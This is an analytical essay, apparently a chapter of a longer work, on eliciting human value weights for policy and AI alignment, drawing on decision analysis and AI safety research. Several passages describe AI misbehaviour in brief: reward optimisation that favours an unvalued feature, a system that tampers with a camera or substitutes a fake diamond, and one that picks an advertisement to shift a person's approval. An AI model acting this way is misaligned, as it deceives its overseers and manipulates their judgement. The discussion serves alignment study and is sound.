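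Feedback can also reward something that nobody values. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a learned reward as a mixture in which a share α reflects whether an output is really acceptable and the rest reflects a feature that raters happened to reward. Suppose α is 0.8. An output with an acceptability of 0.9 and a feature level of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.74. One with an acceptability of 0.7 and the maximum feature level of 1.0 gets 0.76, so the less acceptable output scores higher. If nearly all outputs have little of the feature, the reward will look accurate until an optimiser starts searching for the highest score. The paper's appendix gives an example where training on human feedback reduces the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward seemed predictive beforehand.

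### Attributes missing from the list

Leaving an attribute off the list gives it a weight of zero, which can be much worse than giving it a weight that is too low. Suppose a ministry divides a budget among emergency care, waiting times and privacy, and doubling the spending on any of them adds the same amount of value before weighting, whatever the starting level. With true weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the best division is 60%, 25% and 15% of the money. If the ministry uses 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 instead, the result is as bad as losing about 2% of the budget, however large the budget is. But if nobody lists privacy, the optimal plan under the remaining weights spends nothing on it, and in this model no amount of extra spending on the other two can make up for that.

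Even a small positive weight protects an attribute here, because each further cut does more damage than the last and eventually stops being worthwhile. With a weight of zero, cuts to the attribute never count against a plan.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such omissions. In its model, a person cares about L attributes and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so the robot eventually can't increase one without reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot keeps raising its score on that objective for as long as it can.

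Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and get a better score.

That might still be a good outcome overall. The second theorem shows that it is not if, loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete objective will then eventually push the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition holds, for example, if value and resource use both add up across attributes, every unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value of putting more resources into an attribute shrinks towards zero as its level rises.

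Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the objective. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four levels are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Designers who checked the system early would have seen clear improvement.

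The conclusion assumes that the omitted attribute competes for resources with something in the objective. Otherwise, the robot has no reason to reduce it. The conclusion also assumes that the harm from reducing the attribute is unbounded. If a hospital published all its patients' records, for instance, the harm would be terrible but bounded, because privacy couldn't fall any further. Finally, the optimisation has to continue to the limit, and the objective has to stay fixed.

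Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what happens without some of these assumptions. If the robot keeps all omitted attributes exactly where they are, every gain in its objective is a real gain, though it is hard to preserve things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can update the objective as they go, but to be sure of improvement, they need to list the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one uses. The robot must also not waste resources or change the world too fast for people to respond.

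The two remedies can be combined. At each step, the objective includes only the two attributes where extra resources would currently do the most and the least good, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, this process converges to the best possible state. In theory, then, people who can only think about two attributes at a time can still steer towards the best outcome, if they have enough rounds and can tell which two to pick.

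These theorems concern objectives that omit at least one attribute. Neth discusses the same result in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a simplified measure of value is harmful. According to Cross and colleagues, he considers it insightful but too limited, because a simplified objective can also include every attribute. Cross and colleagues' restaurant agent has such an objective.

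### Deciding without exact weights

The loss bound compares the weights an official uses with her true weights, but she may not have exact true weights. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function, so an approach based purely on maximising one will fail. She may still be sure that her weight on lives is between 0.45 and 0.65, and that range can be enough to make a decision.

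A dispute in Denver shows how this can work. In 1974 the city's police department wanted hollow-point bullets, which are more likely to stop someone from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused worse injuries. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated values from facts by having policymakers say what mattered to them and ballistics experts rate bullets on those attributes. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the one then in use and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

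Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but he adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were undominated. McClelland narrows the choice further. Of the 80 bullets the experts rated, only three could win under any weighted sum of stopping power and low risk of death:

| Weight on stopping power | Winning bullet's stopping power | Winning bullet's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
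| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Council members could therefore put any weight between 0.33 and 0.54 on stopping power and still choose the same bullet. Someone with a weight of 0.7 would have had good reason to object, since the compromise gave her only 65% of the value available.

The first step in a method of this kind is to remove dominated options, which requires no weights. This step removes fewer options as the number of attributes grows. If two plans are equally likely to be ahead on each attribute, independently of the others, the chance that one dominates the other is 1 in 4 with three attributes, 1 in 512 with ten, and about 1 in 550 billion with forty.

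Next, the official states limits on the weights, and a computer checks whether the same plan wins everywhere within them. In an additive model, one plan's lead over another is a weighted sum of the fixed differences between their scores, so the computer only has to check the most extreme combinations of weights within the limits. Plan A beats plan B only if the weight on lives exceeds 0.57. If the official is sure that this weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55, she should build plan B, and asking her more about her values would not change that.

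An order of importance can also work as a limit. McClelland suggests that simple weights calculated from such an order may be accurate enough for most decisions. In the bullet example, choosing by these weights always achieves at least 88% of the attainable value if the order is right. But the order, like the weights, applies only to the stated ranges. When the ministry doubled its cost range, cost replaced lives as the attribute with the largest weight, although nobody cared less about patients than before.

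If the verdict changes within the limits, the computer can calculate how much worse the wrong plan could be. Suppose the weight on lives could be anything from 0.50 to 0.65. Plan B could then be worse than plan A by at most 0.055, and plan A worse than plan B by at most 0.05. The official may decide that the difference is too small to worry about. If the gaps between the plans were ten times as wide, the same uncertainty could leave her with a plan that is worse by 0.55, or about 85 averted deaths, and she would have good reason to think harder.

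The official only has to answer questions that could change the decision. For the 80 bullets, she has to judge at most whether the weight on stopping power is above 0.33 and whether it is above 0.54. Each question is a choice between two specific bullets. These questions may be hard, because people contradict themselves most often when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out. But if she misjudges a close call, the bullet she picks is still nearly as good by her own values as the other one.

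The method works only if the limits contain the true weight. If all the answers used to set them came from one form that exaggerates cost, the true weight may lie outside them, and a verdict that holds throughout the range could still be wrong. The official could use several elicitation methods and set the limits wide enough to include all the results. Dragan similarly recommends that AI systems remain uncertain about what people want instead of settling on a single best estimate. She adds that this won't help if the human feedback is consistently biased.

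Partial weights also don't help with an attribute that nobody has listed. Suppose one hospital plan has much shorter waiting times than the others, but another plan is slightly better on lives, cost and privacy. If waiting times are not on the list, the first step will discard the plan with the short waits before anyone is asked about values.

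## Outcomes outside all human experience

All the evidence so far concerns things that somebody has experienced. For example, an official who knows nothing about blindness can ask a blind person what it is like. AI systems may eventually offer outcomes that nobody has experienced, and Wei Dai argued in 2018 that human judgements of the value of such outcomes might be close to random.

One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter whether she saves it first, if she never intends to resume it? May she delete one of two identical copies running on the same machine? To answer these questions, she needs value weights, such as how much a second copy of a life counts relative to the first. She can't avoid them by leaving everything running, because Dai points out that this could waste resources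 that would have created more value elsewhere.

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machine-learning systems often behave badly in situations unlike those in their training data, a problem known as distributional shift. They also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a system although a person would find them easy.
2. The human mind consists partly of modules that resemble such systems, and evolution and upbringing shaped them on a narrow set of situations.
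3. Human valuation therefore probably makes sense only in a small region of possible situations and behaves arbitrarily outside it.
4. AI systems will take people outside that region, even if they sincerely try to help.

The last step could happen in several ways. AI systems could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or invent pleasures that people find irresistible, like a stronger form of video-game addiction. Dai also worries that systems trying to find out what people most want could in effect be searching for adversarial examples, because an option that exploits a flaw in someone's judgement looks just like an option she loves.

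### Testing the analogy

The claim about machine learning has good support. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, attributes many safety failures to distributional shift and argues that nobody can prevent them by designing a "universally correct" reward function in advance. Value weights that people fix once and reuse forever would be such a function. But machine-learning systems also often cope with new situations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, notes that some pictures fool image classifiers but wouldn't fool a person, and that the classifiers may still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike their training data. People's value judgments could likewise fail strangely in some cases but be adequate in most of those that come up.

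That is much less reassuring if an AI system searches for whatever people rate most highly. Suppose it shows the official 1,000 familiar plans and 10 very strange ones, all equally good by her true values. Suppose also that her ratings contain normally distributed random errors, with a standard deviation of 1 point for the familiar plans and 5 points for the strange ones. On average, the highest-rated familiar plan is overrated by about 3.2 points and the highest-rated strange plan by about 7.7. A system that picks the plan with the highest rating will choose a strange one about 95% of the time.

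The calculation assumes that ratings of strange plans are scattered. One commenter told Dai that he would be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai largely accepted this. He suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of the world, so they can't evaluate a situation too alien to model. Hsee's students were in a similar position when they saw only one candidate's number of KY programs.

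If the official gives every strange plan the same middling rating, the system in the example will almost never choose one. But being indifferent about a single attribute is as risky as leaving it off the list.

The biggest difference in the analogy is that image classification has correct answers. If a classifier labels a bus as an ostrich, people can see the mistake. The same commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong when those values are the standard. Dai had no formal answer, but he thought some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. Values learned in childhood or backed by a deep philosophical justification seem less arbitrary than values caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain. He thought random extrapolations to alien situations are more like the values caused by a cosmic ray.

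Part of this point does not depend on which values are correct. If the player's answer about the two copies depends on which question comes first, or if she rejects it once she sees what it implies, there is good reason not to let an AI system optimise for it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose approach relies on human judgement, asked what the analogy adds to the widely accepted claim that people judge badly in some situations. He pointed out that the available solutions for people look quite different from those for machine-learning systems. For instance, engineers can retrain a classifier on the pictures it got wrong, but nobody has a list of correct answers about the creatures in the game.

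### Reasoning, confusion and delay

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people's quick value judgements would be horribly wrong outside present-day environments. He was less sure about explicit reasoning, which has worked well in settings very different from the ones humans evolved in. Adversarial examples, by contrast, make AI systems fail on inputs very close to their training data. Dai replied that reasoning might eventually reach the right judgements if people had enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he said that it is often wrong in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only a few people would ever get there. He also expected reasoning to have its own adversarial examples, in the form of extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. Shah agreed with Dai on balance.

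Explicit reasoning has had its greatest successes in science and engineering, where people can find mistakes by experiment. Reasoning about values gets much less correction, as in the discussion of Dai's game. One commenter applied a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experiences because society loses them. By this principle, the player may delete one of two identical copies but must not shut down an unsaved game. Dai replied with a case in which two creatures live in isolated computers, and one can blow up the other for a small reward. Aaronson's principle seems to permit the killing, because the killer never had access to the victim's knowledge and so loses nothing when it is destroyed. The principle also takes no account of whether the creatures are suffering.

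This was progress because it revealed a problem with one possible answer. But Dai tested the principle against his intuitions about another very strange case, and his own argument gives people reason to distrust such intuitions.

People may at least notice when their intuitions and their reasoning disagree. Another commenter on Dai's posts considered gut feelings the safer of the two, because they can stop someone from acting on a grand theory of society that implies killing a whole class of people. Dai came to see intuition and reasoning as checks on each other, though not very strong ones. Both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people believe what suits them, or people can be so confident in one that they override the other. Even when people notice a conflict, it isn't clear what they should do. Dai thought the checks often work against manipulation by other people, with Nazism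 and cults as possible exceptions, but would probably fail against more powerful optimisation.

Shah mentioned a machine learning finding that makes this worry more plausible. Adversarial examples that fool one neural network tend to fool others with different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Intuition and reasoning presumably differ more than two neural networks do, but both have learned from the same person's experience.

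Shah also replied that researchers who hope to improve safety step by step, as AI systems become more capable, don't have to solve the problem yet. Dai thought this made sense but wanted these researchers to acknowledge that somebody would have to solve it eventually. Christiano expected AI systems to do far more work than people on how to deliberate well, but warned that a lot of damage could happen before they can do that work.

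### Three ways to lack a weight

If the official can't say how much an outcome matters, it makes a big difference why she can't.

She may already have a weight without knowing what it is. If asked how much it matters whether a paused creature ever resumes, she might have no immediate answer but hold firm views about anaesthesia, comas and dreamless sleep, and comparing these cases would always lead her to the same conclusion. Information and reasoning can both help her, and sometimes she lacks only facts. The commenter who expected to be indifferent between alien situations also said he couldn't choose between investing in education and in health care, mainly because he couldn't predict the results. A single confident answer is weak evidence that she had a weight all along, because people often construct their preferences while answering. The evidence is stronger if several different descriptions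 and arguments all lead her to the same answer.

Another possibility is that no exact weight exists. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither seems more creative. If they were exactly equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would be ahead of Michelangelo, but that doesn't seem right either. Chang concludes that the two are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls parity. She rejects the alternative explanation, that they can't be compared at all, because Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine improving that sculptor in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that any single tiny step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Others suspect that the boundary between comparable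 and incomparable is just vague, since similar chains of tiny steps seem to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap.

A range of weights can represent parity, but an additive value model with exact weights can't, because one total is always higher unless the two are equal. Plan A beats plan B only if the weight on lives exceeds 0.57. Suppose the official's values limit this weight to between 0.50 and 0.65 but don't determine it further. Then neither plan is better. If the designers improve plan A so that it averts 92 deaths instead of 90, the threshold falls to about 0.56, which is still within the range. The new version of plan A is better than the old one, but it still isn't better than plan B.

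The official has no hidden weight to find here, so more information about herself wouldn't help. Reasoning might narrow the range, but once she has considered everything relevant, she can only decide. In later work, Chang argues that people in such cases can give themselves a reason to choose an option by committing themselves to it. If so, an AI system that correctly predicted the official's choice would be predicting a commitment she had not yet made.

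She should also keep track of her earlier decisions. If she switches from the improved plan A to plan B, and later from plan B to the original plan A, neither switch is a mistake, but two more people die than if she had kept the improved plan.

A weight can also be missing because the outcome would change the person who judges it. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) compares some major choices, such as having a first child, to an offer to become a vampire. Nobody can know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change what a person wants. Existing vampires may all say they love it, but they are judging with the preferences the change gave them, so it is hard to know how much their testimony should count.

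The hospital plans could have a similar effect. Suppose people who live with plan A, which protects privacy poorly, gradually stop caring much about privacy, and their weights become 0.65 on lives, 0.30 on cost and 0.05 on privacy. By these weights, plan A scores about 0.70 and plan B about 0.64. People who live with plan B keep the second set of weights, by which B is better, so each plan is the better one by the weights of the people who would live with it.

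Even with a perfect forecast of how satisfied people would be under each plan, the official wouldn't know how much their satisfaction should count if the plan itself changed their values. Reasoning may help more. She could count new values only if people would have agreed to the change beforehand, but this rule would also exclude changes for the better that people resisted at the time. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask themselves whether they want to discover who they would become. This is reasonable for someone deciding about her own life, but the official is deciding for everyone who uses the hospital.

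### Judging only the next step

People who can't judge distant outcomes may not need to. Under one proposal, they judge only whether the next step would keep them safe, informed and able to decide later. They leave later decisions to the people who will face them, ideally with more knowledge and experience.

A comment under *Thoughts on Iason Gabriel's Artificial Intelligence, Values* quotes a post in which Christiano hopes for AI systems that help him check whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes and stay informed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by controlling machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner can see the diamond on camera, but the system may choose a plan that tampers with the camera or replaces the diamond with a fake. The researchers want to train the system to answer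 simple questions honestly, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The owner could then reject a bad plan without understanding how it works.

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on such narrow questions. Earlier work on related problems often emphasised evaluating actions that push the world into unfamiliar states, but they deliberately set that aside. They argue that honest answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI system. In a later discussion of the report, Christiano explained that, ideally, each person would say what they want their own future to look like rather than evaluate a very different world.

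This would limit human judgements to the cases where Dai thinks they make sense. The official would ask whether next year's patients will be safe, whether the ministry will know what is happening in its hospitals, and whether it could still abandon the plan. She wouldn't need to know what a hospital system should be like a century from now.

Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter 38*, gives another reason not to fix the long-term goal now. An AI system that optimised a single goal over the long term would need answers to very difficult questions, such as what makes someone the same person over time and how to compare populations of different sizes. He discusses an alternative, an AI system that evolves along with people. He expects and wants his own stated preferences to change as he learns more.

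Carlsmith makes a related argument about AI systems' motives. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that optimising hard enough for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world with almost no value. An AI system would then need exactly the right goals for people to safely let it optimise this hard without ever correcting it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a system a "sovereign". Carlsmith thinks researchers should aim instead for systems that follow instructions and refuse to do things such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world. Because these refusals concern actions rather than distant outcomes, a system with quite alien motives could still be safe, provided it refuses in the dangerous situations it actually encounters.

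If he is right, people never need to produce a set of value weights good enough for unlimited optimisation. But they would still have to decide what to ask for, and a perfectly obedient AI system would build the wrong hospital if the ministry asked for it. Carlsmith hopes very capable AI will help people with such decisions, including whether to give AI systems more authority later. He acknowledges that a system might find a harmful option that its refusals don't quite cover, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems to turn down power if they are smarter than people and have alien motives.

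### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Keeping later choices open is most valuable when a plan is irreversible and people might learn more by waiting. Suppose that by the official's considered values, a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Approving it now has an expected value of 4. Waiting a year costs 1. Let q be the probability that she finds out during that year whether the plan is good, in which case she approves it only if it is. If she finds out nothing, she approves it anyway. The expected value of waiting is

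7q + 4(1 − q) − 1 = 3 + 3q

This is greater than 4 only if q is greater than one third. If the official has a weight that she can't yet reach, a year of thought and discussion might well justify waiting. If she is uncertain only because she has no exact weight, she has nothing to find out and loses a year. If the plan would change the people who judge it, they may learn what it is like only after it is too late to refuse.

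Waiting also has irreversible effects, since patients who die during the year won't benefit from a better plan. Dai describes a similar dilemma for AI systems that don't know what someone wants, when asking her might corrupt her values. A cautious system might be unable to decide, or have to choose many inferior options because they seem safe, while a less cautious one might corrupt her values despite trying hard not to.

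Small risks also add up over many steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of permanently damaging people's ability to decide, the chance of avoiding that damage over 1,000 steps is about 37%. An overseer who checks one step at a time would need to notice risks much smaller than the ones people normally worry about.

### What counts as being able to decide later?

Often, several options will all keep people safe, informed and able to decide later, so the official needs another way to choose between them. If they differ only in familiar ways, such as cost, she can use ordinary value weights. But they may also differ in how they shape the people who will decide later.

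Christiano and colleagues discuss a small example of this. A person will see one of many possible advertisements and doesn't understand how they would affect her values. Beforehand, she has no strong preference among them, and she would be equally willing to leave later decisions to her future self whichever one she saw. An AI system could exploit this by choosing the advertisement that leads her to approve of whatever it does next, even though no single advertisement would seem to threaten her ability to decide.

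One safeguard is to have people judge the predicted results of a step before it happens. If an AI system's reward depends on whether people approve afterwards, it has an incentive to change what they approve of. Judging in advance removes that incentive, but present people would have to judge a change they may not understand. Alternatively, the later decision could depend on what most of the possible future versions of a person would say, so that a version who saw a carefully chosen advertisement would count for very little. An AI system would then have to predict the answers of versions who will never exist, which is a form of simulated deliberation.

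The official may also have to trade off safety, information and the ability to decide later. People under constant protection may be very safe but have little freedom to choose. Telling them everything about a dangerous technology keeps them informed but makes misuse easier. These three aims are therefore attributes too, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that preserving people's long-term agency may be a more robust standard for safe AI than following their intentions. Anyone who uses this standard to compare options that protect agency in different ways will face similar trade-offs.

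How much choice people keep depends on how their remaining options differ, as well as on how many there are. A ministry that can choose later among 100 nearly identical hospitals has less real choice than one that can choose between a hospital and a network of village clinics. To compare the two, the official has to decide which differences matter, and that again depends on her values.

These judgements are still much easier than valuing an alien future. People have long experience of weighing safety against freedom, and they can set minimum levels for each without agreeing on exact weights. The official can then reject any option that falls below a minimum, whatever the weights are. Under the proposal, people therefore have fewer judgements to make, and those that remain are difficult but possible.

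Who else is making decisions in the meantime also matters. Dai points out that people who consider their values simple and settled can tell their AI systems to block any message that might change their minds. People who are uncertain need to hear new arguments, so they can't do this and are easier to manipulate. Competing AI systems might reach an agreement instead of fighting over people's values. But Shah reports that Dai expects the terms to reflect each side's power, which may favour those with simpler values. Shah found this plausible but was not confident. If Dai is right, people who postpone their decisions may have less influence when they make them.

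Some questions about value can't wait, even if everyone cooperates. Suppose the ministry's AI system proposes running a very detailed simulation of how patients would fare under a new plan, and the simulated patients might be sentient. The ministry can stop the simulation at any time, but if the patients are sentient, stopping it might amount to killing them, so starting it may not be reversible. The ministry would then also have to ask whether the plan keeps the simulated patients safe, informed and able to decide. It needs at least a rough idea of how much they count before it starts the simulation.

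## AI help that leaves the decision with people

Officials may not yet be able to say how much a simulated patient counts, or how much privacy they would give up to prevent a death. They could ask an AI system for help and still set every value weight themselves. How much of the final answer comes from the AI system depends on the kind of help they ask for.

### Five kinds of help

The table lists the main kinds, from least to most influential.

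| Help | What the AI system receives | What it returns | Where it can steer the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing outcomes | A forecast for each plan | A description she can understand | The units, comparisons and reference points |
| Choosing the next trade-off to ask about | Her answers so far | One more question | The plans that the question should separate |
| Pointing out inconsistent answers | All her answers | Answers that can't all be right | Which conflicts it reports and which repairs it offers |
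| Drafting principles for her to correct | Her answers and reasons | A text and what it implies in sample cases | The wording and the choice of cases |
| Arguing for and against a weighting | A set of weights | A case for each side | How well it argues each side |

Even true descriptions can change how much weight people give to an attribute, as the exam scores showed. Having an AI system choose the next question seems less likely to do so, and it can save the official a lot of work. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that estimates a person's values from a few survey answers. After each answer, it updates its estimate and picks the question expected to give the most information about how the person would answer other questions. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of what the best question offered at the start.

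Suppose a system of this kind has narrowed the official's weight on lives only to between 0.45 and 0.65, with every value equally likely. Plan A is the best choice if her weight is above 0.57, so there is a 39% chance that she should build it. Asking whether her weight is above 0.57 would settle the choice. The system doesn't ask how she divides the rest between cost and privacy, because her answer couldn't change which plan is best. But if somebody later adds a cheap plan with poor privacy, that answer may decide the choice. Whoever draws up the shortlist therefore influences which of her values the system asks about.

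An AI system has more room to steer people when it points out their inconsistencies. Suppose the official gives lives 100 points, cost 60 and privacy 40, which favours plan B, but picks plan A when she sees the two plans together. To make her points fit her choice, she has to reduce the combined points for cost and privacy from 100 to below 75. She could cut cost to below 35, cut privacy to below 15, or cut both by just over a quarter. Each change would make plan A win, but they would lead to different choices among later plans. If the system mentions only the cut to privacy, she may well accept it without thinking of the others.

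She may also have no reason to change her points. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, someone with these weights picked plan A about 38% of the time because the two plans are so close. A conflict would be much stronger evidence of a mistake in her weights if one plan scored far higher than the other.

### One round of drafting and correcting

In reply to a comment on their research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind sketched a procedure for drafting a constitution, a set of written principles for AI systems to follow. Carefully selected and trained people answer questions and deliberate about them. An AI system turns their answers into a proposed constitution and works out what it would mean in different scenarios. The people then review the proposal. If they disagree with it, the system may have missed something in their answers, or they may have forgotten to mention a trade-off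 or an exception. They write critiques, and the system revises the draft. It can also challenge a critique that seems to contradict their earlier answers, so that they re-examine their reasoning. The procedure is a thought experiment, and Bridgers and colleagues report no test of it.

A round on the hospital example might start with a committee that values the full cost saving at 60 averted deaths and the full privacy improvement at 40. The AI system drafts two principles: the ministry should pay up to about £1.7 million to avert a death, and it should treat the full privacy improvement as equal to 40 averted deaths. The system then applies these principles to the two plans. Plan A averts 30 more deaths, but plan B's lower cost is worth 24 deaths and its better privacy is worth 16, so plan B is ahead by 40 to 30.

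The system also shows the committee a case in which one hospital leaks psychiatric notes and another leaks the same number of appointment times. The draft treats the two leaks as equally bad. The committee objects and decides that a leaked appointment time should count for only a quarter as much as in the draft. If all of plan A's extra leaks are appointment times, plan B's privacy advantage shrinks from 16 deaths to 4, and plan A wins 30 to 28. One member then writes that no number of lives could justify leaking a medical record. The system points out that she had agreed to value privacy at 40 deaths, so she has to give up one of the two positions.

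The committee has found an exception that its first answers left out, which is what the procedure is for. But it changed its verdict because of the case the system happened to pick. If the system had shown a plan that put all the longer journeys on one village, the committee might never have reconsidered privacy, and would then have built plan B.

In the same exchange, Bridgers and colleagues qualified the claim that people are "definitionally" more accurate than AI systems about human preferences. They accept that people can misjudge their own values, for instance under time pressure, and that the word "accuracy" may mislead. They mean that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if the information is hard to get. This claim is much more defensible, and it is enough to justify asking people, though it doesn't imply that their first answers are right.

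The commenter thought trying to make people more accurate was doomed, because their conclusions depend on what they have read and how somebody frames the arguments. A person might also regard her snap judgements as an important part of being human. The commenter preferred AI systems that learn a version of human values that is robust to such inconsistency. If a system could predict the committee's verdict, the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that someone would still have to check the predictions against what people say, and keep checking as their values change.

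### What AI-led interviews find out

Much of the research on AI-led elicitation goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). In that study, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their decisions in new cases. The 388 participants each worked in one of three areas: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked one group about sample cases, another yes-or-no questions and a third open-ended questions. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead.

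GPT-4's questions produced better predictions than the paragraphs participants wrote in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the researchers took into account how quickly the predictions improved. Participants generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph. The advantage was not statistically significant for stealing bread, the topic closest to value weights, so the evidence is weakest there.

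One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". Bridgers and colleagues' procedure should reveal this kind of gap between a principle and a case.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's preferences. They compared how often people who had answered GPT-4's questions and people who had written paragraphs said "yes" to each test case, and saw no shift. This is encouraging, but each method had only 20 to 30 people in each area. Comparing averages would also miss changes in opposite directions, such as when the questions make one person stricter and another more lenient.

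An AI system can also infer people's values from ordinary conversation. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared a chart of their values based on an established questionnaire with one that a language model had inferred from their chats, without knowing which was which. Of these participants, 75% found the questionnaire's chart more accurate and 25% found the model's more accurate. The two sources correlated moderately, at about 0.58. The model did worse on values that had never come up in conversation, but its chart sometimes revealed errors in the questionnaire results. One participant realised from the model's chart that she had misread some of the questions.

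In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten broad questions and then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants also answered 25 dilemmas between competing values or obligations. OpenAI's GPT-5 then tried to predict each person's choices.

| What the prediction used | Average score |
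|---|---|
| The whole interview | 0.400 |
| The ten broad questions only | 0.395 |
| The interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.392 |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |

An hour of conversation made essentially no difference to how accurately GPT-5 predicted people's choices. Tailored follow-up questions did no better than four fixed ones, which 26 of the participants had also answered. Su and colleagues had another AI model examine 453 wrong predictions, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. People had described fears, values and ways of coping that were relevant to the dilemmas but didn't determine what they would choose. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types.

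The study is small, and no person checked the AI model's audit. It also doesn't show how much improvement was possible, since some participants would probably have answered differently on another day, as many did in the kidney experiments. But an improvement of more than about three percentage points is unlikely, and the result makes sense because an official can talk for an hour about caring for patients without revealing whether her weight on lives is 0.55 or 0.60.

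Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios with the same structure as the decisions people will face, such as a forced trade-off under a stated constraint. Their four fixed questions were a step in this direction but did not help, so they think the questions must be even closer to the real decision. Decision analysts' trade-off questions are about as close as one can get.

### Helping a group find common ground

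When officials disagree, an AI system can also act as a mediator. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements (32, for example) that the group might agree on. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines these predictions to pick a winner. In the experiments, members also ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote critiques of the winner. They then ranked revised statements and chose between the original winner and the revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

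Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to this success. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight than that.

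The predicted votes are a weak point, because the model may predict some members' preferences less accurately, perhaps if they write in non-standard English. Somebody also has to choose how to combine the votes, which is itself a value judgement. An earlier version of the system could count everyone's predicted preferences equally or consider only the least satisfied member. In a representative British sample, different groups' views moved in the same direction on certain topics. They may have been responding to good arguments, or to some tendency in the machine's drafts.

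A statement that everyone endorses may also leave the weights undecided. Suppose half of the hospital committee gives lives a weight of 0.60 and the other half 0.50. All of them could sign a statement that saving lives comes first but cost and privacy matter too, and they would still disagree about which plan to build. Asking for statements that include a price, such as £2 million per death averted, would make the disagreement harder to hide, but it would probably also make the machine less successful at finding common ground.

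### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

The fact-checking experiment that Jain and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind has most clearly measured how AI help affects human judgement. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by high-quality human raters. They built an AI system that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the system's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

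The 475 people who checked the sentences without help were right 75.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote among the people who had rated the same sentence raised this to 80.6%, below the AI system's 87.7%. But people did better than the system on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. The researchers therefore let people decide those sentences and used the system's verdict for the rest.

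| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI system | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI system, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI system's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

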